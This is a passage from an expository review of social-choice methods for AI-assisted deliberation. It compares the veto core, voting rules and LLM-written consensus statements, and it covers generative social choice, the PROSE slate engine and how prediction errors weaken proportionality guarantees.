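| Voting by veto | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.0013 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0026 | not reported |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 | not reported |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0337 | not reported |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0180 | 0.1751 |
| LLM, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0101 | 0.2775 |
| LLM, given the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0131 | 0.2313 |
| LLM, given statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0054 | 0.1980 |
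| LLM, given persona descriptions | 0.0030 | 0.0056 | 0.1065 |

Voting by veto did far better with 20 statements than the theory guarantees. Plurality did worse than picking a statement at random, probably because a statement can be the first choice of one camp and rank near the bottom for everyone else.

Schulze's average is also low, but the objection to Schulze concerns individual discussions, where it occasionally did much worse. On abortion, the 99th percentile of its critical $\varepsilon$ was 0.143, compared with 0.016 for voting by veto. The Borda count, which Chooi and colleagues suggest as a simple compromise, had the same 99th percentile as Schulze.

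They also say that the LLM's statements had a lower critical $\varepsilon$ than the Schulze winners. This is true for abortion, but on four of the six topics the Schulze winners beat every version of the LLM.

The test probably understates how much the choice of rule matters. Each persona had to write a "bridging statement" aimed at common ground, so few of the 100 statements were likely to be hostile. Even on abortion, 58% of randomly chosen statements had a critical $\varepsilon$ below 0.01. A model produced all the rankings in this part of the study, and its 100 personas may disagree less than 100 people would. But Chooi and colleagues repeated the comparison of voting rules on human rankings, including those from the Habermas Machine experiments, and found the same order, with Borda best among the standard rules and plurality worst.

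### Near-identical drafts

Schulze's protection against vote-splitting is formally called clone-proofness. Two statements are clones if every participant ranks them next to each other. A rule is clone-proof if removing one clone never changes the result, except that the other clone may win in its place.

Chooi and colleagues argue that clone-proofness can do harm. Suppose that an LLM writes 99 neutral statements, which participants regard as interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority. If 51% of participants prefer the insult, it wins under Schulze, because the 99 neutral statements count as a single alternative. Under the veto core, any group of more than 1% of participants who prefer the neutral statements can block the insult, because those statements together have a probability of 0.99. The 51% cannot block the neutral statements, because the only alternative they prefer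 has a probability of 0.01 and they would need more than 0.49.

However, the same arithmetic can work against the minority. If the model wrote 99 interchangeable insults and one neutral statement, and 2% of participants enjoyed the insults, that 2% could block the neutral statement, but the other 98% could not block the insults. Schulze is unaffected by the repetition and would choose the neutral statement. The veto core is therefore safer for minorities if the model's most frequent statements are reasonable, and clone-proofness is safer if they are not.

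Clone-proofness is also fragile, because it applies only if every participant ranks the two statements next to each other. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, studies what happens when nearly everyone does. Suppose 50 participants rank three statements A, B, C, another 50 rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. Everyone but the last participant ranks A and B next to each other, so B is a near-copy of A. A wins because 51 of the 101 participants put it first. But if the platform removes A, B does not take its place, because C beats B by 51 to 50. Any rule that follows the majority when there are two options has this problem.

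A weaker requirement is that the platform can remove at least one of the two near-copies without changing whether either of them wins. Schulze also fails this requirement when there are four or more statements, however few participants separate the pair. In Delemazure's example, one near-copy wins when both are in the election, but if the platform removes either one, the other loses. An LLM that happens to write an idea twice could therefore help that idea win.

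Delemazure also analysed 2,581 sets of rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, in each of which five people ranked four statements. In 36.5% of the sets, at least two statements were perfect clones, about twice the share expected from random rankings. The tests left out Schulze but included Ranked Pairs, another clone-proof rule, which Delemazure expects to behave similarly. The table gives the share of pairs for which removing either statement left the result essentially unchanged.

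| Pairs of statements | Ranked Pairs | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect clones | 100% | 91% |
| One of the five people separates them | 83% | 73% |
| All pairs | 62% | 48% |

A clone-proof rule helps with near-copies, but one dissenting participant in a group of five breaks the guarantee in about a sixth of cases.

### Which statements the model tends to write

A platform that uses the veto core must choose which model writes the statements and what instructions to give it, and these choices determine how hard each statement is to block. Chooi and colleagues accept that participants must find the mix of statements broadly acceptable. They suggest using a base model, one not yet trained to be an assistant, because such models seem to be more politically moderate. Another option is a model trained to be neutral.

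The results for conservative personas show why using an ordinary assistant is risky. Given only the topic of abortion, the LLM wrote statements with an average critical $\varepsilon$ of 0.28 for conservatives, worse than a random conservative's statement. For progressives, the average was 0.02. Describing the participants to the model narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Chooi and colleagues' third suggestion, which they used in the experiments, is to pick a participant at random and have the LLM write a statement from that person's perspective. This seems the easiest to defend, because a group's share of the statements then matches its share of the participants. A minority still cannot choose the result. If a 30% minority prefers its 30% of the statements to all the others, it can block only the majority statements that it ranks near the bottom. The majority can block all of the minority's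 statements if it prefers all of its own to them. The winner is then a majority statement that the minority finds relatively tolerable.

Several statements may have a critical $\varepsilon$ of 0, and the test does not rank them. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest Borda score, which would favour statements that are popular as well as hard to block.

### Fairness while the text is being written

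The Habermas Machine and the veto core evaluate finished statements. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) apply fairness to each step of the writing. An LLM builds a text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Blair and Larson prompt a separate copy of a model with each participant's opinion. They treat the probability its copy gives a text as a measure of how much the participant would like that text.

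Their proved guarantee is for a lottery over statements. If $p(X)$ is the chance of publishing statement $X$ and $u_i(X)$ is its value to participant $i$, they choose the lottery that maximises

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_X p(X)\,u_i(X).$$

This lottery is in the core, in a different sense from the veto core. Suppose any group could control a share of the probability equal to its share of the participants, so that a group with 30% of the participants could assign 30% of the probability to any statements it liked. No group could use its share to make some of its members better off without making others in the group worse off.

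If seven of ten participants value only X and the other three value only Y, the lottery publishes X with 70% probability and Y with 30%. This is fair before the draw, but either result leaves some participants with nothing they value, so the published statement is hardly common ground. If each side valued a compromise 80% as much as its favourite, the lottery would always choose the compromise.

The calculation also requires a list of every possible text. With two options for each token, there are about $10^{15}$ texts of 50 tokens. Blair and Larson shorten the list by choosing several tokens at a time, but the guarantee then does not account for any statement left off the list.

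One way to produce a single statement is to search for the text that is best for the participant who likes it least, though there is no proof that the search finds it. A test on three discussions from the Habermas Machine data measured each statement's perplexity for the worst-off participant. Perplexity is low when a text is predictable to a model. The best search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts, 9.67 for a prompted version of the Habermas Machine and 15.69 for the original machine's statements.

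These numbers are weak evidence that people would prefer the statements. The same small Llama model wrote the new statements, guided the search and calculated the scores, whereas a different model wrote the original machine's statements. Blair and Larson checked the measure against ratings from 42 people and found the correlation still somewhat low, although it rose when the model had more of each person's opinion.

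Focusing on the worst-off participant also gives a lot of influence to whoever is hardest to please. Tessler and colleagues report that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried a similar rule. In Blair and Larson's system, a participant could probably gain influence by writing a more extreme opinion. Voting by veto gives everyone the same number of vetoes, however strongly they feel.

### When nothing deserves consent

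A statement can be in the veto core even if nobody finds it acceptable, because the test uses only rankings. Suppose that four participants consider five statements, A, B, C, D and E. Each participant finds three of the first four acceptable and ranks the other one last, and no two participants rank the same statement last. All four rank E second to last and find it unacceptable. Voting by veto removes A, B, C and D, each of which three people accept, and leaves E, which nobody accepts.

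In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) use a case of this kind to argue that participants should report which options they find acceptable as well as how they rank them. They study collective consent, the question of which options a society should permit. The answer can be several options or none. They give three reasons to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

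Their approval-weighted veto core combines the first two. Only people who find an option unacceptable can help to block it, and their power depends on how many others accept it. If $s$ people accept the option, a group $T$ blocks it when

$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{s},$$

where $S$ is again the set of options that the whole group prefers. An option that nobody accepts fails automatically. If 70 of 100 people accept an option, the other 30 can block it if it is among the worst 43% of options for all of them, up from 30% under the ordinary core. A majority that rejects an option can always block it.

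In the example with four participants, this rule rejects all five statements. A deliberation platform using it would report that it found no common ground, which is more honest than publishing E. But the rule may be too strict for small groups, since here one person's objection is enough to remove a statement that the other three accept.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. In one, people had ranked four AI-written answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, accepting every answer with majority approval meant accepting at least one that a minority could have blocked under proportional veto power. In 52 cases, a version of the veto core that lets only objectors block, but does not adjust their power, accepted an answer without majority approval. The approval-weighted core accepted no answers of either kind.

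The approval-weighted core does not enforce the third principle, however. In 175 of the 319 cases, at least one answer had unanimous approval, and in most of these the core also accepted answers that someone had rejected. Dong and colleagues fix this by comparing the remaining options in pairs, with a method that always ranks a unanimously approved option above one that anybody rejects. A platform that needs only one statement could apply the same principle by publishing a draft that everyone accepts whenever there is one.

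## Writing a proportional set of statements with generative social choice

The veto core tests whether a single statement is common ground. If participants disagree about something as basic as whether abortion should be legal, several statements may describe their views better than one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for an LLM to write a slate of statements that each represent an equal share of the participants.

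Ordinary voting has two limits that an LLM could remove. Voters can choose only among options that somebody has already proposed. The 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, offered nothing between staying in the European Union and leaving it. Votes also don't show what people would think of a text that nobody has written yet. An LLM can write new options and predict how people would react to them, but nobody can prove that it does either well. Fish and colleagues therefore first prove what a procedure guarantees if the LLM's answers are exact, and then measure how good its answers are in practice.

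### Two questions for the model

The procedure uses two kinds of LLM query. In a discriminative query, the LLM predicts how highly participant $i$ would rate statement $s$, as a number $u_i(s)$. In a generative query, the LLM is given a set of participants and a number $r$, and has to find the statement, out of all possible statements, whose $r$-th highest rating in that set is as high as possible. The statement only has to suit one person when $r$ is 1, but it has to suit even the least satisfied member when $r$ is the size of the whole set.

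With $n$ participants and $k$ places, each statement should represent $n/k$ people, so the procedure sets $r$ to $n/k$ (rounded if necessary). It then repeats three steps until the slate is full:

1. Ask the model for the statement with the highest $r$-th rating among the remaining participants, and add it to the slate.
2. Assign to it the $n/k$ remaining participants who would rate it highest.
3. Set those participants aside.

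Suppose four participants need two statements, and only three statements are possible. Ratings run from 0 to 6.

| Participant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2.75 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Second-highest rating | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Each statement represents two people, so the first round selects the statement with the best second-highest rating. This is A, which represents participants 1 and 2. Among the other two participants, the second-highest ratings are 0 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so C completes the slate. All four participants prefer their assigned statement to B, even though B has the highest average rating and would be a natural choice for a single statement.

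### Balanced representation with degrees of agreement

Fish and colleagues introduced balanced justified representation for this task. Their general version replaces the yes-or-no approvals of the Remesh comparisons with a rating level $\theta$. A slate satisfies it if the platform can assign participants evenly to its items, with $\omega(i)$ as participant $i$'s item, so that no group $G$, statement $s$ and level $\theta$ meet all three conditions:

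$$|G|\ge\frac nk,\qquad u_i(s)\ge\theta\ \text{ and }\ u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\ \text{ for every } i\in G.$$

If the only ratings are 0 and 1, only level 1 matters, so the definition reduces to the earlier one. Here $s$ can be any possible statement, including one nobody has written.

If the model's answers are exact, the procedure always satisfies this requirement. Suppose a group of at least $n/k$ people all rate some statement $s$ at $\theta$ or higher. Everyone eventually gets a statement, and at the start of the first round in which a member of the group gets one, the whole group is still waiting. At least $n/k$ of the remaining people therefore rate $s$ at $\theta$ or higher. The model could have answered with $s$, so the statement it gave must have scored at least as well as $s$. Everyone assigned to that statement, including the member of the group, rates it at $\theta$ or higher, so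 the group has no valid complaint.

The common level $\theta$ makes the requirement weaker than it may look. A stronger version would rule out any group of $n/k$ people who all prefer some statement to the one they have, but Fish and colleagues show that this can be impossible. In their example, two camps of three people share three statements, so one camp gets at most one. Preferences within each camp form a cycle, so whichever statement that camp gets, two of its members prefer the same alternative, and two people are enough to form such a group.

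Extended justified representation, the stronger standard from voting theory, would give different slates because it adds up a person's ratings of every statement. Suppose a slate has room for two statements and must represent two participants. Each participant has a specific statement that they rate at 3 and the other rates at 0, and both rate two vaguer statements at 2. Adding up favours the vague pair, which gives each person a total of 4 instead of 3. Under the balanced requirement, the slate must contain the two specific statements. This seems right for a summary, since a reader learns more from one accurate account of a person's view than from two vague ones.

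However, the balanced requirement is not always the more proportional of the two. Suppose there are six participants and four places on the slate, and three of the participants approve the same two statements. Although these three are half the group, the slate may include only one statement they approve. If two of them are assigned to it, only the third has cause to complain, and one person is too few for the complaint to count under the requirement.

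### How many people fit in one prompt

A generative query has to describe every participant it covers, so a large consultation may not fit in one prompt. Smaller prompts can break the guarantee. Suppose there are 100 participants and five places, and each prompt covers at most 16 people. Everyone approves one popular statement, but for any 16 people there is also a statement that only they approve. The model can always answer with one of these narrow statements, because it suits the people in the prompt as well as the popular one does. At most 80 people approve any of the five narrow statements chosen this way. The other 20 all approve the popular statement, so they have a valid complaint.

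Larger prompts do not necessarily solve the problem. Fish and colleagues prove that if each prompt covers an eighth of the participants, a reliable procedure needs at least

$$\frac2k\,e^{n/(12k)}$$

prompts in the worst case. For 10,000 participants and six statements, that is roughly $10^{60}$.

These cases are contrived, since they need a separate statement for almost any random collection of people. Real opinions have more structure. Fish and colleagues measure it by the VC dimension $d$, a concept from learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest set of participants for which every possible subset has some statement that its members rate above some level and the rest of the set does not. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements close to their own position, $d$ is 4. The procedure can then work with random samples whose size does not depend on $n$. To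 fail with probability at most $\delta$, it needs prompts covering on the order of

$$k^4\left(d+\log\frac k\delta\right)$$

people. For five statements, $d=4$ and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, this comes to about 12,000, multiplied by a constant that the proof leaves open. The result matters for a national consultation in theory, but a consultation with a few thousand participants would still have to put everyone in the prompt.

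### Five statements on abortion

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on abortion. They recruited 100 US residents online, matched to the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants first wrote about how often they thought about abortion, whether it should be legal, where their beliefs came from and which situations they found unclear. They then summarised in three sentences how society should deal with abortion and why. Finally, they rated how well five example statements captured their opinion, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

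GPT-4o used these answers to predict how each participant would rate new statements. To answer a generative query, software grouped participants with similar views into sets of five to 20. GPT-4o then wrote a statement for each group, aiming to satisfy its least satisfied member, and the procedure kept the statement with the best predicted ratings among all remaining participants.

Three of the five resulting statements support legal abortion as a woman's decision. One supports making abortion illegal in most cases. The last opposes abortion as a form of birth control but accepts it if the mother's life is in danger, or early in a pregnancy that resulted from rape or incest. This division matches the sample well, because about 60 of the 100 participants had most preferred one of the two clearly pro-choice examples.

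To check the slate, Fish and colleagues recruited 100 new people to rate its statements alongside five from a simpler method, in which GPT-4o read all the original responses and wrote a slate in one go. For each slate, the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

| Result | Procedure's slate | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
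| People who rated it "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| People who rated it "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| People who rated it below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who all rated the same statement from the other slate at or above some level, while rating their own assigned statements below it. Such a group would need 20 members to break the balanced requirement, and both groups were smaller, so neither slate failed this test. But the test used only five alternative statements for each slate, while the requirement covers every possible statement.

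The high ratings are good evidence because they come from people whose opinions were never given to the model. The average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, so the high ratings weren't simply due to generous raters. However, the researchers chose the assignment after seeing the ratings, which makes both slates look as good as possible. The comparison suggests that the procedure added only a little to what one prompt could do, at least for 100 people and a topic on which GPT-4o can already state the usual positions.

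An earlier pilot for the same project was about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Of 100 new participants, 75 said that a statement on the slate captured their opinion "perfectly", and another 18 said "mostly".

### A word budget instead of a fixed number

The three pro-choice statements are so alike that the participants rated them almost identically. When every statement takes one equal place in the slate, repetition shows that a view is common, but it wastes the reader's time. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) instead let the organiser set a total length of $B$ words. Each of the $n$ participants controls $B/n$ words, so a statement of $c$ words needs about $cn/B$ supporters. With 80 participants and 160 words, a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. If 90% of participants hold one view, it should take up 90% of the text,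 in one long statement or several short ones.

The new procedure first looks for statements that people would give the highest rating. At each rating level, it asks the model for statements of various lengths. If enough of the remaining participants are predicted to rate a statement at that level, the procedure adds it to the slate and sets aside as many supporters as the statement's length requires. When it finds no more such statements, it lowers the level and tries again.

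Boehmer and colleagues also drop the assumption that the model's answers are exact. They allow for four kinds of error:

- A predicted rating may be wrong by up to $\beta$.
- A new statement may have only a share $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best possible statement would have.
- Those supporters may rate it up to $\delta$ below the level that the procedure asked for.
- The model may miss good statements that use more than a share $\mu$ of the word limit, because GPT-4o often writes less than it is allowed to.

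With these errors, a group can have a valid complaint about a missing statement only if it is at least $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times the usual size and every member rates their assigned statement more than $2\beta+\delta$ below $\theta$, the level they would all give the missing one. For example, if $\gamma$ and $\mu$ are both 0.8, $\beta$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0, the group must be at least 56% larger than usual, and every member must rate their assigned statement more than two levels below $\theta$.

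The prediction error counts twice because it can affect the result in two ways. The model may underestimate how much supporters like a good statement, so the procedure accepts it only after lowering its standard by $\beta$. The model may also overestimate how much a participant likes their assigned statement, by up to $\beta$. No procedure can improve on $2\beta+\delta$, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that the increase in group size is also close to the best possible.

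### PROSE

PROSE, short for Proportional Slate Engine, is their working version of this procedure, again using GPT-4o. It needs only a word limit and some text from each participant. Participants don't have to answer a survey or rate any examples. Language models tend to rate short, generic statements too highly, so PROSE deducts up to one point from a statement's predicted rating if it leaves out details the participant gave.

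Boehmer and colleagues tested it on four sets of texts. Three sets contained 80 online reviews each. Two of these were about a contraceptive pill, one with a balanced range of opinions and the other with mostly extreme opinions, and the third was about a weight-loss drug. The fourth set contained comments by 41 participants in an earlier Polis consultation in Bowling Green. The limit was 160 words for the reviews and 164 for Bowling Green.

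They compared PROSE with four other methods. The first gave GPT-4o only the topic and asked it for a proportional slate, and the second also gave it all the texts. The third divided the participants into clusters and wrote one statement for each, with length proportional to the cluster's size. The fourth was a version of PROSE that wrote five statements with no length limit, and its slates were two to three times as long as the others.

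Using a separate prompt and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored from 1 to 6 how well each person's assigned statement captured their opinion. The table shows the average score. The percentage is the share of 100 alternative statements, sampled from those PROSE wrote during its run, that gave some group a valid complaint.

| Method | Pill, balanced | Pill, extreme | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
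|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
| PROSE, five statements | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| GPT-4o with the texts | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
| GPT-4o with only the topic | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

PROSE did best on every measure. The paper reports a 10–40% advantage in average score, though the figures in its table work out to 6–40%. Two of the three narrower leads on the weight-loss reviews are not statistically significant. A score of 3 means the statement captures most of a person's opinion with some omissions, which is a decent result when each reviewer controls two words.

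But one valid complaint is enough to break the balanced requirement, so by these scores all four PROSE slates fail it, at least with the assignments PROSE made. The proofs also don't strictly cover PROSE, because it tries only 12 to 17 different lengths to save money, while the guarantee for inexact answers requires trying every length up to the limit.

The slates also read less well than their scores suggest. The Bowling Green slate has 19 items, six of them about traffic. The balanced pill slate includes "Disappointing." as a complete statement, and two other items say that the pill works well once the side effects "settle down" or "subside". Boehmer and colleagues trace this to the order of the steps. The process first selects a short statement that a few people strongly support, which leaves too few supporters for a longer statement that would have suited them and others. The length budget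 therefore did not remove the repetition. An organiser could merge similar items afterwards and state how many people each one represents.

### How prediction errors weaken the guarantee

A single wrong prediction can break the guarantee. In the example with four participants, suppose the model predicts that participant 4 would rate C at 1 instead of 3. B then wins the second round, even though participants 3 and 4 both rate B at 2 and would both rate C at 3 or higher. They have a valid complaint, but the platform's figures show a perfectly balanced slate.

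Fish and colleagues' procedure depends only on which ratings are higher than others, so an error is harmless if it makes the model's ratings equally too cautious for everyone. Errors that affect some people more than others are dangerous, for instance if the model is less accurate about one political camp.

In the abortion study, predictions missed the real ratings by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6, and put 86.7% of pairs of ratings in the right order. These predictions are fairly accurate, but the guarantee for inexact answers depends on the largest error, which cannot be smaller than the average. Even if every prediction were off by 0.93, the guarantee would allow a group to be nearly two levels worse off than it should be. If some predictions were off by three levels, the guarantee would be meaningless, because the allowed shortfall would cover the whole scale. The ratings from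 new participants are therefore much better evidence for the abortion slate than the theorem.

The evidence for PROSE's predictions is weaker. Boehmer and colleagues tested them on 51 Bowling Green participants who had each cast at least five votes for and five against other people's comments. For 84% of them, the average predicted rating was higher for five comments they had supported than for five they had opposed. Guessing would score 50%, and averaging over five comments makes the test easier than predicting a single vote. The prompt used to evaluate the slates also scored 84%, but the two prompts' results had a correlation of only 0.13. Boehmer and colleagues take this low correlation as a sign that the evaluation was independent. It also suggests that at least one prompt is a noisy measure of how strongly people feel.

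Errors in writing are harder to measure because nobody knows what the best possible statement would have been. Fish and colleagues compared GPT-4o's statements with ones participants had written, using 1,000 random groups of four. In 79% of the groups, the best of four generated statements had a higher predicted rating from the least satisfied member than any of the four human statements. However, errors in the predicted ratings would also affect this result.

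To get some idea of how quickly proportionality breaks down, Boehmer and colleagues simulated 100 populations of 60 people with known preferences. With exact answers, their procedure never left a valid complaint. When ratings could be off by one level and the model found statements with at least 85% of the possible support, 45 of the 100 slates left one. A faster version, closer to the one in PROSE, failed in 65. The failures were usually much milder than the worst case the theorem allows.

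Small groups are probably represented least reliably. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) had a model predict which few simulated people could best represent a whole population, then asked only those few for answers. This is faster than generative queries, which need many calls to an LLM (PROSE took between 31 and 65 minutes for at most 80 people). But the chosen answers met a proportionality requirement less often as their number grew from three to ten. Kraiczy and colleagues suspect this is because a larger set has to represent smaller groups, for which prediction errors matter more. An organiser who asks for more statements to include minorities may therefore be relying on the method where it is least reliable.

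Fish and colleagues propose a "trust, but verify" procedure in which participants would vote on the finished slate and on one another's own statements. The organiser would adopt the slate only if no large enough group had a valid complaint based on those statements. Otherwise, the organiser could choose a slate that is balanced with respect to the statements people had voted on. This protects against any error by the model, including errors caused by a participant hiding instructions to it in a comment. But it also brings back the problem of missing votes, since 100 participants would each have 105 statements to judge. Checking only the most popular statements with a random sample would require fewer votes and would catch the largest omissions.

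### Whether a slate is a collective position

The abortion slate includes both the position that abortion should be legal and the position that it should be illegal in most cases. No legislature could adopt it, and nobody holds all five views. The 20 people assigned to the statement against abortion were very critical of the three in favour. GPT-4o also wrote each statement in the voice of one imaginary person and was instructed not to mention disagreement. On this view, the slate is a list of several groups' positions, and participants who want a collective position have to settle on one text. The Habermas Machine is meant to help them do that, and Chooi and colleagues test whether it succeeds.

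The case for the slate is that a single text can hide what people think. A single text on abortion, for example, would have to be vague or side with the majority. Parliaments represent a country although their members disagree, and nobody expects the members to agree before they have debated. Likewise, an official can learn from a slate which views exist and roughly how many people hold each. Boehmer and colleagues accept that their statements may conflict, and say that the method should at most inform decisions.

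The second argument is convincing when the goal is a report, and the first when the goal is a decision. A slate describes a group's opinions, but it becomes the group's position only if participants on every side agree that it describes them fairly, and even then only in a limited sense. Neither study asked participants whether they agreed. Fish and colleagues' new participants rated the statements one by one, and nobody judged the slate as a whole. An organiser could easily add that question.

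Officials should also be careful about looking for common ground in a slate, because a group too small to be guaranteed a statement may disagree with all of them. All five abortion statements accept that abortion should be legal in at least some circumstances, but at least five of the 100 new participants gave the highest possible rating to a statement on the other slate that would ban abortion in all cases.
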